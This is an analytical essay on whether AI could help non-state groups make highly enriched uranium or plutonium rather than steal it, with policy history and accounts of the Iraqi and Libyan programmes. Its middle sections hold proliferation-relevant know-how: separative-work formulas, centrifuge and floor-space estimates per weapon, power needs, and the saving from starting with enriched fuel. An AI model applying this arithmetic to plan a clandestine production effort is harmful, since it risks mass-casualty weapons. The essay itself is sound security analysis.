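# Could AI let non-state groups produce fissile material instead of stealing it?

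## Fissile material and why terrorists were expected to steal it

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which nuclei split and release neutrons that split more nuclei. Very few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Neither occurs in nature in useful amounts, and making them takes industrial plants that so far only states have built or licensed. Analysts of nuclear terrorism have therefore long assumed that a group wanting a bomb would have to steal or buy its material.

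That assumption concerns non-state groups, such as terrorist organisations, that act without a government's resources or protection. They were unable to make fissile material partly because they lacked scientists and engineers who knew how. Artificial intelligence now offers technical knowledge to almost anyone, which raises the question of whether such a group could use it to make the material instead of stealing it.

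### Why natural uranium will not do

Uranium from a mine is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons and so slightly different weights. About 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects states' nuclear activities, classes uranium-235 as "fissile", meaning that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split it. Uranium-238 splits only when a sufficiently fast neutron hits it.

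In a lump of natural uranium, a neutron mostly hits uranium-238 nuclei. These slow it down or absorb it without splitting, so the chain reaction dies out. Some reactors run on natural uranium by using a material that slows the neutrons down, but their reaction is steady and far too slow to cause a nuclear explosion.

A weapon therefore needs a much higher share of uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is at least 20% uranium-235. Weapons programmes usually aim for about 90%, though the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, warns that all HEU can be used in weapons. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, is below 20% and cannot be used directly in a weapon.

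### The two production routes

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 above its natural level. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them using the small difference in their mass or in how they absorb light. All but two of the significant enrichment plants listed in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook use gas centrifuges. These are fast-spinning machines that each separate the isotopes slightly, and plants link many of them together so that the slight separations add up. Worries about small plants usually concern laser enrichment, which uses light that acts on one isotope more than the other.

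Plutonium is made in a reactor. When uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Plutonium makes up only a small share of the used fuel, around 1% in the most common type of power reactor, according to SIPRI, and less than half that in some others. Extracting it chemically is called reprocessing. This is easier than enrichment in one respect, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and well-known chemistry separates them. But it also requires access to a reactor's used fuel, which is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

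The separative work unit (SWU) measures the work of dividing uranium into two parts, one richer in uranium-235 than the starting material and one poorer. Dividing the SWU needed to produce a quantity of HEU by the SWU a plant delivers each year gives the production time in years. SIPRI puts the annual capacity of an American pilot plant at 3,000 to 4,000 SWU, that of North Korea's known plant at Yongbyon at 8,000 to 16,000, and that of Russia's largest plant, at Novouralsk, at 13.3 million.

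Fourteen countries operate enrichment plants and five run civilian reprocessing, according to *Fissile material stocks*, a running tally by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts. Pakistan and North Korea both enrich uranium, so a country need not be rich or a scientific leader to do it, but neither list includes a non-state group.

### How much a weapon takes, and how much exists

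The IAEA's planning figure for one weapon is the "significant quantity", which is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is not the least a bomb could use, though people often read it that way. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure includes an allowance for losses during manufacture, and the IAEA uses it to decide how often inspectors must visit. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg of plutonium. Moore points out that if the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, with a budget that is already short. The significant quantity is therefore a reasonable measure of the scale of a production effort, but a poor guide to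 the smallest amount that is dangerous.

The IAEA also sets a value for natural uranium, 10 tonnes. A group making its own HEU would have to start with tonnes of natural uranium and enrich it, while a group stealing HEU would be looking for tens of kilograms.

Existing stocks are vast compared with these amounts. National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study for the US government by the country's main scientific advisory body, gave figures for May 2022 that analysts still quote. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) updates them to the beginning of 2025. All figures below are approximate and in tonnes.

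| Material | May 2022 | Start of 2025 | Of which in weapons or available for them | Of which not available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,250 | 1,240 | 1,100 | 140 |
| Separated plutonium | 550 | 570 | 140 | 430 |

The apparent fall in HEU means little by itself, since the 2022 estimate was uncertain by about 125 tonnes either way, or thousands of significant quantities. The rise in plutonium is better founded, because much of that stock is civilian material that governments declare each year. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) records that Russia reported 66.1 tonnes of civilian plutonium for 2024, up from 64.9 the year before. "Not available for weapons" describes a legal or political status, but nearly any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, including plutonium from power reactors.

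At 8 kg each, 570 tonnes of plutonium is about 71,000 significant quantities. A thief would need only a tiny fraction of that, and fissile material is held in many places. The National Academies count 22 countries with at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium, and roughly 85 civilian facilities that still run on HEU, 56 of them in Russia. Most HEU belongs to nuclear-armed states and is entirely outside international safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks on states. Even where safeguards apply, the state holding the material is responsible for protecting it from burglars and dishonest employees.

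### "No material, no bomb"

These facts suggested a strategy, and its best-known statement is *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2002), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives by Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security. Bunn told the committee that HEU and plutonium do not occur in nature in significant quantities and are so hard to make that production is "well beyond the plausible capabilities of terrorist groups". But a well-organised group that obtained enough material might manage to build a crude weapon, and the material is easy to carry off and hard to detect in transit. Bunn's reasoning was "no material, no bomb", so guarding every stockpile well enough would make nuclear terrorism impossible.

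Two years later Graham Allison, also at Harvard, brought the same idea to a wider public in his book *Nuclear Terrorism*, where he wrote, "No fissile material, no nuclear explosion, no nuclear terrorism". The book argued that an attack was inevitable on the current path, but that governments could prevent it at a price they could afford.

A terrorist group must "make, steal, or buy" its fissile material, in the words of William Tobey, a colleague of Bunn's. For defenders, buying is equivalent to stealing, because anything on sale must have left some state's stock through theft, corruption or a deliberate transfer. (Bunn thought in 2002 that a hostile state was unlikely to hand over a weapon it could not then control.) If groups also cannot make the material, guarding the stocks becomes a complete answer rather than one sensible measure among several. *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, an article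 in Issues in Science and Technology from the start of President Bush's second term, argues that because the material is too difficult for terrorists to produce, securing the world's stocks would reliably prevent nuclear terrorism.

Governments acted on the risk of theft, at least for a time. The number of states with weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1991 to 24 by the last Nuclear Security Summit in 2016.

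The premise that terrorists could not make fissile material has had much less attention than the conclusion that they would have to steal it. Bunn's testimony has only a couple of sentences on the premise, followed by pages on fences, guards and smuggling. That was reasonable when nobody serious disputed the premise, and there was a good historical reason to believe it. Bunn later told Canadian parliamentarians, in remarks reproduced on openparliament.ca, that more than 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went into making the nuclear material rather than designing and building the weapon. But the project was a 1940s crash programme that invented its methods as it went, so this figure is weak evidence of what someone starting now would need to build and run a plant.

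Later statements of the premise are just as firm, but several cover only the present or near future, so they could be correct when written and stop being true later. The Tobin Project's *Make America Safe* calls production by terrorists extremely unlikely "in the foreseeable future". The National Academies say in their chapter summary that non-state groups "currently" lack the technical ability, but a page later they say without qualification that such groups cannot build and run the plants.

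Even before anyone was thinking about AI, some people in the field expected the technical barriers to producing fissile material to weaken. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that more groups would overcome the barriers to HEU as enrichment technology spread, although the cases it cited, Pakistan's transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all involved states. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, an article looking back on the book of that name, Allison (2018) listed the spread of nuclear know-how and advanced manufacturing among the factors that had raised the risk. The article's example was the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had centrifuge parts made in workshops in Malaysia, but the network's customers were also governments.

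### Why AI reopens the question

Allison's article is also unusually candid about a failed forecast. In 2004 Allison judged a terrorist nuclear explosion within ten years more likely than not, and bet $51 against colleagues' $49 on it. Allison lost, and then gave odds of at least 51% for the period to the end of 2024, which also passed without a nuclear attack. Two misses at nearly even odds would happen about one time in four even if the odds were right, but they still call for some explanation, given how much material there is. Better security may be part of it. Allison stressed that terrorists had mostly been "technically challenged", lacking the skills and organisation to use the opportunities they had, and wrote that the whole picture could change "dramatically overnight" if they overcame this.

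AI is the obvious candidate for lowering the barrier to producing fissile material. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, divides that barrier into knowledge, infrastructure and finances, and judges that together they very likely exceed what even a well-funded group could muster. The National Academies similarly cite the need for industrial facilities and scientific expertise. A capable AI model can supply expertise by explaining a field to a newcomer, checking calculations and helping to diagnose faulty equipment, but it cannot supply tonnes of uranium, a building, money, or years without detection.

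The effect of AI therefore depends largely on how much of the barrier was expertise. On one view, physics sets a plant's minimum size, and its builders need the same machines, power and time however much they know, so AI would remove one obstacle and leave the others. On another, past programmes were large and slow mainly because people were learning by trial and error, so better advice would also save staff, money and years. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and that written instructions do not fully convey, complicates the second view. If enrichment and reprocessing depend heavily on it, a model's uplift (the ability it adds beyond what a group could get from other available means) may be much smaller than its knowledge of the subject suggests.

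Bunn said in 2002 that nuclear weapons differ from chemical and biological ones because the essential ingredients of the latter can be found in nature, so no one can lock them all up. Natural uranium is also found in nature. If groups could enrich it themselves, much of that difference would disappear, and even perfect security at every existing store of fissile material would no longer be enough. Official thinking had not gone that far when the National Academies reported in 2024. Their report mentioned AI as something adversaries might exploit "to access these materials", which is a concern about existing stocks.

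No one can directly test whether AI could let a non-state group produce fissile material, because that would mean helping a group to make it. The evidence is all indirect. It comes from calculations of plant size, the history of state programmes, the record of armed groups, the commercial development of laser enrichment, what is known about detecting secret plants, AI's results in engineering and manufacturing, tests of AI models on nuclear questions, and expert judgement, including a few surveys.

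## Calculations of how large a production plant must be

Physics only partly determines the size of an enrichment plant, so advice from AI might help shrink it. The work needed for each kilogram of HEU is fixed, and anyone can calculate it without knowing what kind of machine will be used. But the work one machine does in a year varies widely. The best commercial centrifuges do about sixty times as much as the simplest ones in recent use, and the number of machines, the floor space and much else depend on how much each machine does.

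### The separative work formula

The textbook formula for separative work compares the uranium that enters a plant, the feed, with the two streams that leave it, the enriched product and the waste, known as tails:

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms. The terms xp, xt and xf are the shares of uranium-235 in each, written as fractions, so that 90% is 0.9. V is the "value function":

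V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V measures how far a batch of uranium is from an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the batch gets purer in either isotope, so the nearly pure uranium-238 in the waste also has a high value. The sorting that the plant has done is the total value of the two streams that come out minus the value of what went in.

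*Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, a 2009 article from the Federation of American Scientists, compares an enrichment plant to a pump of fixed power, which can lift a lot of water a short distance or a little water a long distance. In the same time, one plant can enrich a large amount of uranium slightly, for a reactor, or a small amount highly, for a weapon.

The masses follow from the fact that no uranium disappears. John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer that the physicist wrote in May 2026, gives the ratio of feed to product as:

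F/P = (xp − xt)/(xf − xt)

This example assumes a plant that produces one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The plant's feed is natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), and its waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, which Holdren calls a typical choice.

| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 | 90% | 1.758 | 49 |
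| Waste | 6,035 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 34,828 |
| Feed | 6,063 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 29,521 |

Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives about 5,400 SWU, and the feed comes to about six tonnes of natural uranium.

Published figures are close to this. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen 2015) gives about 5,000 SWU for one significant quantity. Holdren's figure of 202 SWU per kilogram at 93% works out at 5,400 for the same 25 kg of uranium-235. FAS gives 6,400 SWU for 27.8 kg at 90%. This figure is higher because of a different choice about the waste, and it fits a plant that leaves only 0.2% uranium-235 there. Such a plant does more enrichment work but uses about five tonnes of uranium instead of six. Operators normally choose between the two based on the relative prices of uranium and enrichment work.

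### From work to machines

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, defines separative work as the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and by the output of each. Dividing 5,400 SWU by one machine's yearly output therefore gives the number of machine-years needed. A thousand machines running for one year, or 250 running for four, would provide a thousand machine-years.

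The outputs in the table come from FAS, Holdren and Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control. Iran Watch published its estimates after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025.

| Centrifuge | Output (SWU a year) | Machine-years for one significant quantity | Source of the output figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's first generation, 2009 estimate | 0.5 | 10,800 | FAS |
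| Iran's first generation, later production data | 0.8 | 6,750 | Iran Watch |
| Iranian models based on a Pakistani design | 4 | 1,350 | Iran Watch |
| Iran's most advanced model in large-scale use | 6.6 | 820 | Iran Watch |
| Modern Western commercial machine | 50 | 110 | Holdren |

The first two rows describe the same machine. Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009) followed a running argument between FAS and another Washington institute over the machine's actual output, and found no simple answer. Outside experts could not agree on the output of the Natanz plant even though inspectors were visiting it and publishing figures, so estimates for a plant that nobody has seen deserve even less confidence.

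The count of 110 machines in the last row comes from dividing one number by another and does not describe a plant that anyone has built. Centrifuges work in linked chains, usually with hundreds or thousands of machines, according to *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards* (Bunn, 2021), a set of lecture slides.

The same division converts the capacity of known plants into significant quantities per year. North Korea's plant at Yongbyon, at 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, could make between one and a half and three. Holdren puts Iran's capacity before the 2025 strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year from 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges, or 11 to 18 significant quantities. In the 1970s the United States planned a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 8.8 million SWU a year, enough for about 1,600. Commercial plants are huge because reactors need tonnes of fuel. A plant that made enough material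 for one weapon a year would be far smaller, so the size of commercial plants is a poor guide to the size needed for a weapon.

The floor space a plant needs depends on how many centrifuges it has. Iran Watch allows about one square metre per centrifuge, the spacing used at Natanz, so 3,000 machines need roughly 3,000 square metres, about the area of two ice hockey rinks. At that spacing, the 6,750 first-generation machines needed to make one significant quantity in a year would fill a little over four rinks, and the 1,350 better ones would fit into one. These estimates cover only the hall where the machines stand.

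### Why better machines matter and why they are hard to make

Output per machine is the one quantity in this calculation that engineering can change. The work required stays at about 5,400 SWU regardless of the operator's skill, but moving from the second row of the table to the fourth eliminates almost 90% of the machines and most of the building. Anything that sped up the design of good centrifuges would have its largest effect on output per machine. Governments have recognized this danger for some time. Bunn says that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited research on advanced centrifuges mainly because a plant with a few good machines is easier to hide than one with many poor ones.

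A centrifuge does more work mainly by spinning faster, which puts more stress on its parts, so they must be stronger and more precisely made. The American experience suggests that manufacturing centrifuges is at least as hard as designing them. *Centrifuge Enrichment* (Staats, 1978), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for the US Congress, examined the planned 8.8 million SWU plant. The plant needed tens of thousands of centrifuges, which the government had been developing since the 1960s. But none of the companies due to supply them could yet make them in those numbers, and the supply of some critical materials was uncertain.

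GAO reported in 2026 that the United States still lacked a fully domestic enrichment capability. In January 2026, BWX Technologies opened a facility to develop centrifuge manufacturing for national defence as part of a $1.5 billion government contract, according to Nuclear News' *BWXT’s Centrifuge Manufacturing Development Facility opens in Oak Ridge* (2026). By August the technology had reached only the pilot-plant stage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO report analyzes nuclear fuel efforts in national security and commercial sectors*.

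This evidence supports only limited conclusions. American programmes stopped and started for reasons of politics and price as well as engineering, and they aimed at machines that would run cheaply for decades. Someone who wanted 28 kg of HEU and did not care about the cost could accept much worse machines. The physicist R. Scott Kemp has argued that many more countries could build simple early centrifuges than people usually assume. Simple centrifuges are easier to make than advanced ones, but a plant still needs thousands of them, and each has to work.

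### Electricity

Electricity use is less likely to draw attention to a centrifuge plant than to a gaseous diffusion plant. Diffusion, which the United States relied on for decades, forces uranium in gas form through a long series of filters and takes a great deal of power. Staats reported that a centrifuge plant would need about 96% less electricity than a diffusion plant of the same capacity. The planned American centrifuge plant would have used about a tenth of the output of one large power station, while a diffusion plant of equal capacity would have used the output of at least three. In fiscal year 1977 the government ran its existing diffusion plants at only 80% of capacity because it could not get enough power for them.

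Diffusion plants were also large for economic reasons. The US government considered them uneconomic below about nine million SWU a year, but thought a centrifuge plant a third of that size could be economic. The diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, once used as much electricity as a city the size of Nashville, according to the US Department of Energy. It was the last diffusion plant in the world when its operator announced its closure in 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed*. The belief about power therefore applies to a technology that is no longer in use.

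Holdren gives a figure of 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU for modern commercial centrifuges. At that rate, 5,400 SWU would take 540,000 to 810,000 kilowatt-hours. Over a year, this is a steady draw of roughly 60 to 90 kilowatts, which would cost under $100,000 at American industrial prices. Less efficient machines would use more, but Bunn says a plant making enough HEU for one bomb a year would use less power than a typical supermarket. The need for electricity would therefore not seriously hinder such a plant or reliably reveal it. Uranium leaks or other signs may reveal a plant, but that needs separate evidence.

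Commercial prices for separative work are also low. The Department of Energy expected its centrifuge plant to produce it at about $86 a unit in 1978 dollars, and at that rate one significant quantity would cost less than half a million dollars. No non-state group could buy at that price, which depended on spreading more than $4 billion of construction costs over 25 years of production at enormous scale. But it does show that most of the money in enrichment goes into building the plant, and very little into running it long enough to make one weapon's worth.

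### Starting from enriched fuel

The six tonnes of natural uranium and the 5,400 SWU both assume that a group has no enriched uranium to start with. Starting with uranium that someone else has already enriched saves most of the work, more than the enrichment percentages suggest. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5% uranium-235, as in reactor fuel, takes 71% of the separative work needed to reach 93%, and that enriching it to 60% takes 97%.

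The reason is that a plant handles far more material in the early stages than in the later ones. It needs 232 kg of natural uranium to produce 1 kg at 93%, but only 19.7 kg is left by the time the uranium reaches 5%. Holdren puts the remaining work at 58 SWU per kilogram of product, against 202 from natural uranium, so starting at 5% would reduce every machine count in the table above by about 70%.

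To save that work, however, a group would first have to get about half a tonne of enriched fuel for each significant quantity. Almost no one except states and their licensed companies makes this fuel, so the group would again have to steal material, and it would still need a working enrichment plant. A group that stole uranium enriched to 60% would already have HEU, so the plant would be pointless.

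Bunn's slides say theft is not a major issue at enrichment plants that handle only low-enriched uranium, because the material cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, which is technically demanding. That reasoning is sound as long as thieves cannot enrich uranium. The wider strategy of guarding highly enriched uranium and plutonium rests on the same premise. If groups ever became able to run even a small enrichment plant, ordinary reactor fuel would be worth stealing.

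### Plutonium

The scale of the plutonium route, which has no equivalent of the SWU, depends on the reactor's heat output. Each fission releases a roughly fixed amount of heat and some neutrons, a share of which turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Two reactors of about the right size illustrate the scale.

Iran's unfinished research reactor at Arak was designed to produce 40 megawatts of heat. The Iran Primer's *Iran Fact File* estimates that it might have made about 10 kg of plutonium a year, which *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide to the 2015 agreement, says would be enough for one or two weapons. North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon can make up to 6 kg a year, according to 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021). Its usual 5-megawatt rating refers to electricity, and its heat output is several times larger. At the ratio of plutonium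 to heat estimated for Arak, making one significant quantity (8 kg) a year would take a reactor that produces roughly 30 megawatts of heat.

That is about a hundredth of the heat output of a large power reactor, but a reactor of this size is still a large industrial installation that needs many tonnes of fuel and continuous cooling. A centrifuge plant for the same number of weapons uses a few hundred times less power than the smaller reactor gives off as heat.

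A group that could not build a reactor would need used fuel from someone else's reactor. Used fuel from a typical power reactor is around 1% plutonium, so 8 kg of plutonium is spread through some 800 kg of fuel. The rest is mostly uranium, along with fragments of split nuclei, many of which give off penetrating radiation. These fragments are the main reason the work requires shielding and remote handling, which make it difficult to do even a repair that would take minutes in an ordinary chemical plant.

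Experts can rank the two routes differently depending on whether they consider the chemistry or the whole plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, considering the chemistry, calls plutonium separation easier than enrichment. Holdren, considering the whole plant, calls reprocessing more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal and protect. The difference matters for AI because a model can supply knowledge of chemistry but not shielding or remote-handling equipment.

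### The dispute over a small reprocessing plant

In the late 1970s, there was debate in Washington about how small and quick a reprocessing plant could be. In June 1977, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, addressed the question in its chapter *Comparison of Routes to Nuclear Material*. The chapter concluded that a country wanting plutonium only for weapons could use a small reprocessing plant, which would be much simpler to engineer than a commercial one. The Office also thought that many countries could manage plants dedicated to weapons material, since the resources needed were modest. But it thought non-state groups would have to buy or seize plutonium, because building the facilities to make weapons-grade material was "most likely beyond the group's capabilities".

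Two months later a memorandum from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the US government's main nuclear laboratories, claimed that a country could have a simple reprocessing plant working in four to six months. This caused alarm because a country with ordinary power reactors might then extract plutonium from used fuel before anyone could respond.

GAO reviewed the claim the following year in *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978), which separated three questions that the memorandum had combined. GAO agreed that many such countries could build a plant if they had unlimited time. It found that opinions differed widely on how quickly they could do so, and judged four to six months "not highly probable" but credible in some circumstances. The agencies that GAO consulted believed that developing and running a plant secretly carried a substantial risk of detection.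 GAO noted that the agencies' means of detection were limited, and that GAO had only limited access to information on this point.

The review therefore weakened the memorandum but did not refute it. The review also concerned nations with commercial nuclear power, which already had used fuel, trained staff and a government that could direct the use of both. A terrorist group has none of these. Even if the most optimistic estimate of the building time was right, it would show only that a small plant is a modest project for a country with a nuclear industry.

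The Office of Technology Assessment's pessimism in 1977 also does not settle whether non-state groups could produce fissile material. The office stated its view in one sentence without a supporting calculation, and later authors did much the same.

### Building and running the plant

The machine counts above all assume a working plant. Iran Watch says its estimates leave out the time needed to build a plant, install the centrifuges and get them ready. Holdren's equations assume that the plant loses almost no material, and the machine counts assume that the centrifuges run without a break. SWU figures also exclude the work of other facilities, which turn uranium into a gas before enrichment and into metal afterwards.

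Staats shows that centrifuges can perform worse than calculated even for people at a national laboratory, with years of practice and their own test facilities. By 1978 the Department of Energy had more than 200 machine-years of experience with its pilot-plant centrifuges. They had broken down more often than the design report predicted, and several test runs had missed their targets for separative work. The department said that it had found the causes and could correct them, and repairs were turning out cheaper than it had feared. But it had not yet begun testing the type of machine that would go into the full plant, and confidence in that machine rested on engineering judgement.

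Arithmetic rules out making a weapon's worth of HEU in any useful time with a single laboratory bench of first-generation centrifuges, but not with a plant the size of a supermarket, which a country with moderate resources can plainly afford. The figure of 1,350 machine-years is the same for an experienced company as for people who have never kept a centrifuge running for a week, and the calculation doesn't show whether the second group would ever complete that much operation.

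## How long state programmes took and where they failed

The best evidence of how long it takes to get a plant working is the experience of governments that tried, since that time can't be calculated the way a plant's size can. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea are the most useful cases, because none was a leading scientific power when it started and all had help from abroad.

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, compares 17 states that decided to build a bomb. It measures the time from that decision to the first successful test, to the first usable weapon if there was no test, or to the point when the state gave up. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and they took about 17 years on average. If missing knowledge had been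 the main obstacle, the later projects should have gone faster, since more of the science was public by then. But the later average is fragile because it comes from only three countries: South Africa at 5 years, Pakistan at 18 and North Korea at 29.

The table adds figures from narrower sources. The main one for Iraq is *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 article by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who searched the country after the Gulf War. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives the fullest account of Libya, and Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* covers where Pakistan and Iraq got their centrifuge designs. Good totals for staff and money exist only for Iraq, where inspectors could question the scientists and examine the sites after the country lost the war. A dash marks a missing total.

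| State | Years | Staff | Money | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 18, from 1972 (Hymans) | – | – | Designs copied from a European company (Physics Today) | Weapon, using HEU (Hymans) |
| Iraq | 9, from 1982 (Hymans) | 7,000 scientists, 20,000 workers (Davis and Kay) | $5–10 billion (Davis and Kay) | German engineers (Physics Today) | No weapon; at most a few grams of weapon-usable material (IAEA) |
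| Libya | 33, from 1970 (Hymans) | – | – | Khan network (IAEA) | No weapon, no enriched uranium (IAEA) |
| Iran | 26 by 2011, unfinished (Hymans) | – | – | Transfers from Pakistan (Union of Concerned Scientists) | No weapon; 60,000–100,000 SWU a year before the 2025 strikes (Holdren) |
| North Korea | 29, from 1980 (Hymans) | – | – | Transfers from Pakistan (Union of Concerned Scientists) | Weapon, first using plutonium (Hymans) |

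These times cover whole weapons programmes, so they overstate how long it took to make fissile material. North Korea's 29 years end with a test in 2009, but it must have had plutonium by 2006, when an earlier test failed. Hymans counts Iran's project as unfinished after 26 years, but Iran's centrifuges could later have made enough HEU for many weapons a year, even though it had not built a bomb.

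### Iraq's large and costly effort

Iraq first hoped to get plutonium from Osiraq, a research reactor bought from France. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* describes an Israeli campaign against the project. Israeli agents blew up reactor parts at a French factory in April 1979, and may have murdered three engineers who worked for the programme. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. Davis and Kay put Iraq's loss at $750 million.

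Sabotage on this scale would have ended a small organisation's programme, but Iraq expanded its own. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes Reiter's figures for the growth, from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Historians disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons programme before the raid on Osirak. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered scientists to build a weapon. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where there had been none, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route.

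From 1982 Iraq explored five methods of enriching uranium. It put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to pull the isotopes apart. The United States had used the same method in the Manhattan Project. *Iraq's shop-till-you-drop nuclear program* compares the two efforts because both governments paid for several methods at once, not knowing which would work.

Iraq's engineers started from unclassified Manhattan Project data and improved the old method with newer technology. Foreign experts had underestimated the method partly because they did not allow for such improvements. Davis and Kay, who interviewed the staff at length, thought them excellent and judged that they had asked and answered the relevant questions while working on prototypes.

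Iraq had difficulty turning its prototypes into a plant. It built its main complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, at an estimated cost of $2–3 billion, and was building a duplicate elsewhere. The main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 separators. Installation began in January 1990 at about one a month, and when the war came, 8 were running and 17 were being assembled. At least one of the eight was available for less than half the time its designers had planned. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium, at an average of 4% uranium-235. Assuming the same waste level as in the earlier example, that output took about 3 SWU, compared with the 5,400 needed for one significant quantity.

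At full design output, Iraq's Tarmiya plant would have made 15 to 30 kg of HEU a year. Davis and Kay call this enough for one or two bombs, though it is between half and slightly more than one "significant quantity", the IAEA's planning figure. They estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but they did not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 separators work as designed.

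The programme also suffered from infighting. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, reports that in 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. They eventually blamed another agency, but Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ran it, and Saddam then gave him the weapons programme. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays but never did so. In the autumn of 1990 he told Saddam, falsely, that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons.

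Even so, the restructured programme was making some progress. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Bad management made the programme slow and expensive, but a government with billions to spend could probably have kept funding it until it succeeded.

### Libya and the A. Q. Khan network

Libya had a different problem. It could buy almost anything and could make almost none of it work.

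According to the IAEA, a foreign expert came to Libya in the early 1980s to help its technicians develop a centrifuge. Libya had not produced a working one by the time the expert left in 1992. In January 1984, A. Q. Khan offered to sell Libya the technology, but Libya declined because it did not have the people or industry to use it.

Talks with Libya resumed in 1989 and led to a deal. Libya received some drawings and parts in January 1991, but Libyan officials felt the information was not worth the price. In 1992 the United Nations imposed an embargo, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

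Libya went back to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 preassembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. It did not successfully test a single machine until October 2000. Libyan technicians then began linking machines into three small groups, but had finished none by April 2002, when the government moved the equipment for security reasons.

By this time Libya had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better model. Firms and workshops in thirteen countries supplied the order, and parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002. The shipments did not include the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium. Libya renounced its weapons programme a year later without having enriched any.

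Libya had ample raw uranium but never gained the ability to convert it into the gas that centrifuges use. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, around two hundred times the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity. It imported only about 2 tonnes of the gas, which contains less than a quarter of a significant quantity. Even if Libya had had 10,000 working centrifuges, it would soon have run out of material to enrich.

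Having plant designs did not help Libya much. In the 1980s it acquired detailed but incomplete plans for a pilot reprocessing plant that could have recovered about 10 kg of plutonium a year. According to Libya, the project never got as far as choosing a site.

Much of this history depends on what Libya told the inspectors. The IAEA calls several of Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has no credible evidence against a statement but not enough to confirm it. The account of the 10,000 centrifuges is better supported, because the agency could check it against equipment, shipping records and interviews with members of the network.

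Braut-Hegghammer explains why so little of Libya's nuclear programme worked. Libya trained too few scientists and engineers, could not easily dismiss those who failed to turn up, and filled the gaps with foreigners, some of whom went on strike. Staff left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. When other equipment broke, nobody could repair it. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor because the operators could not filter its cooling water.

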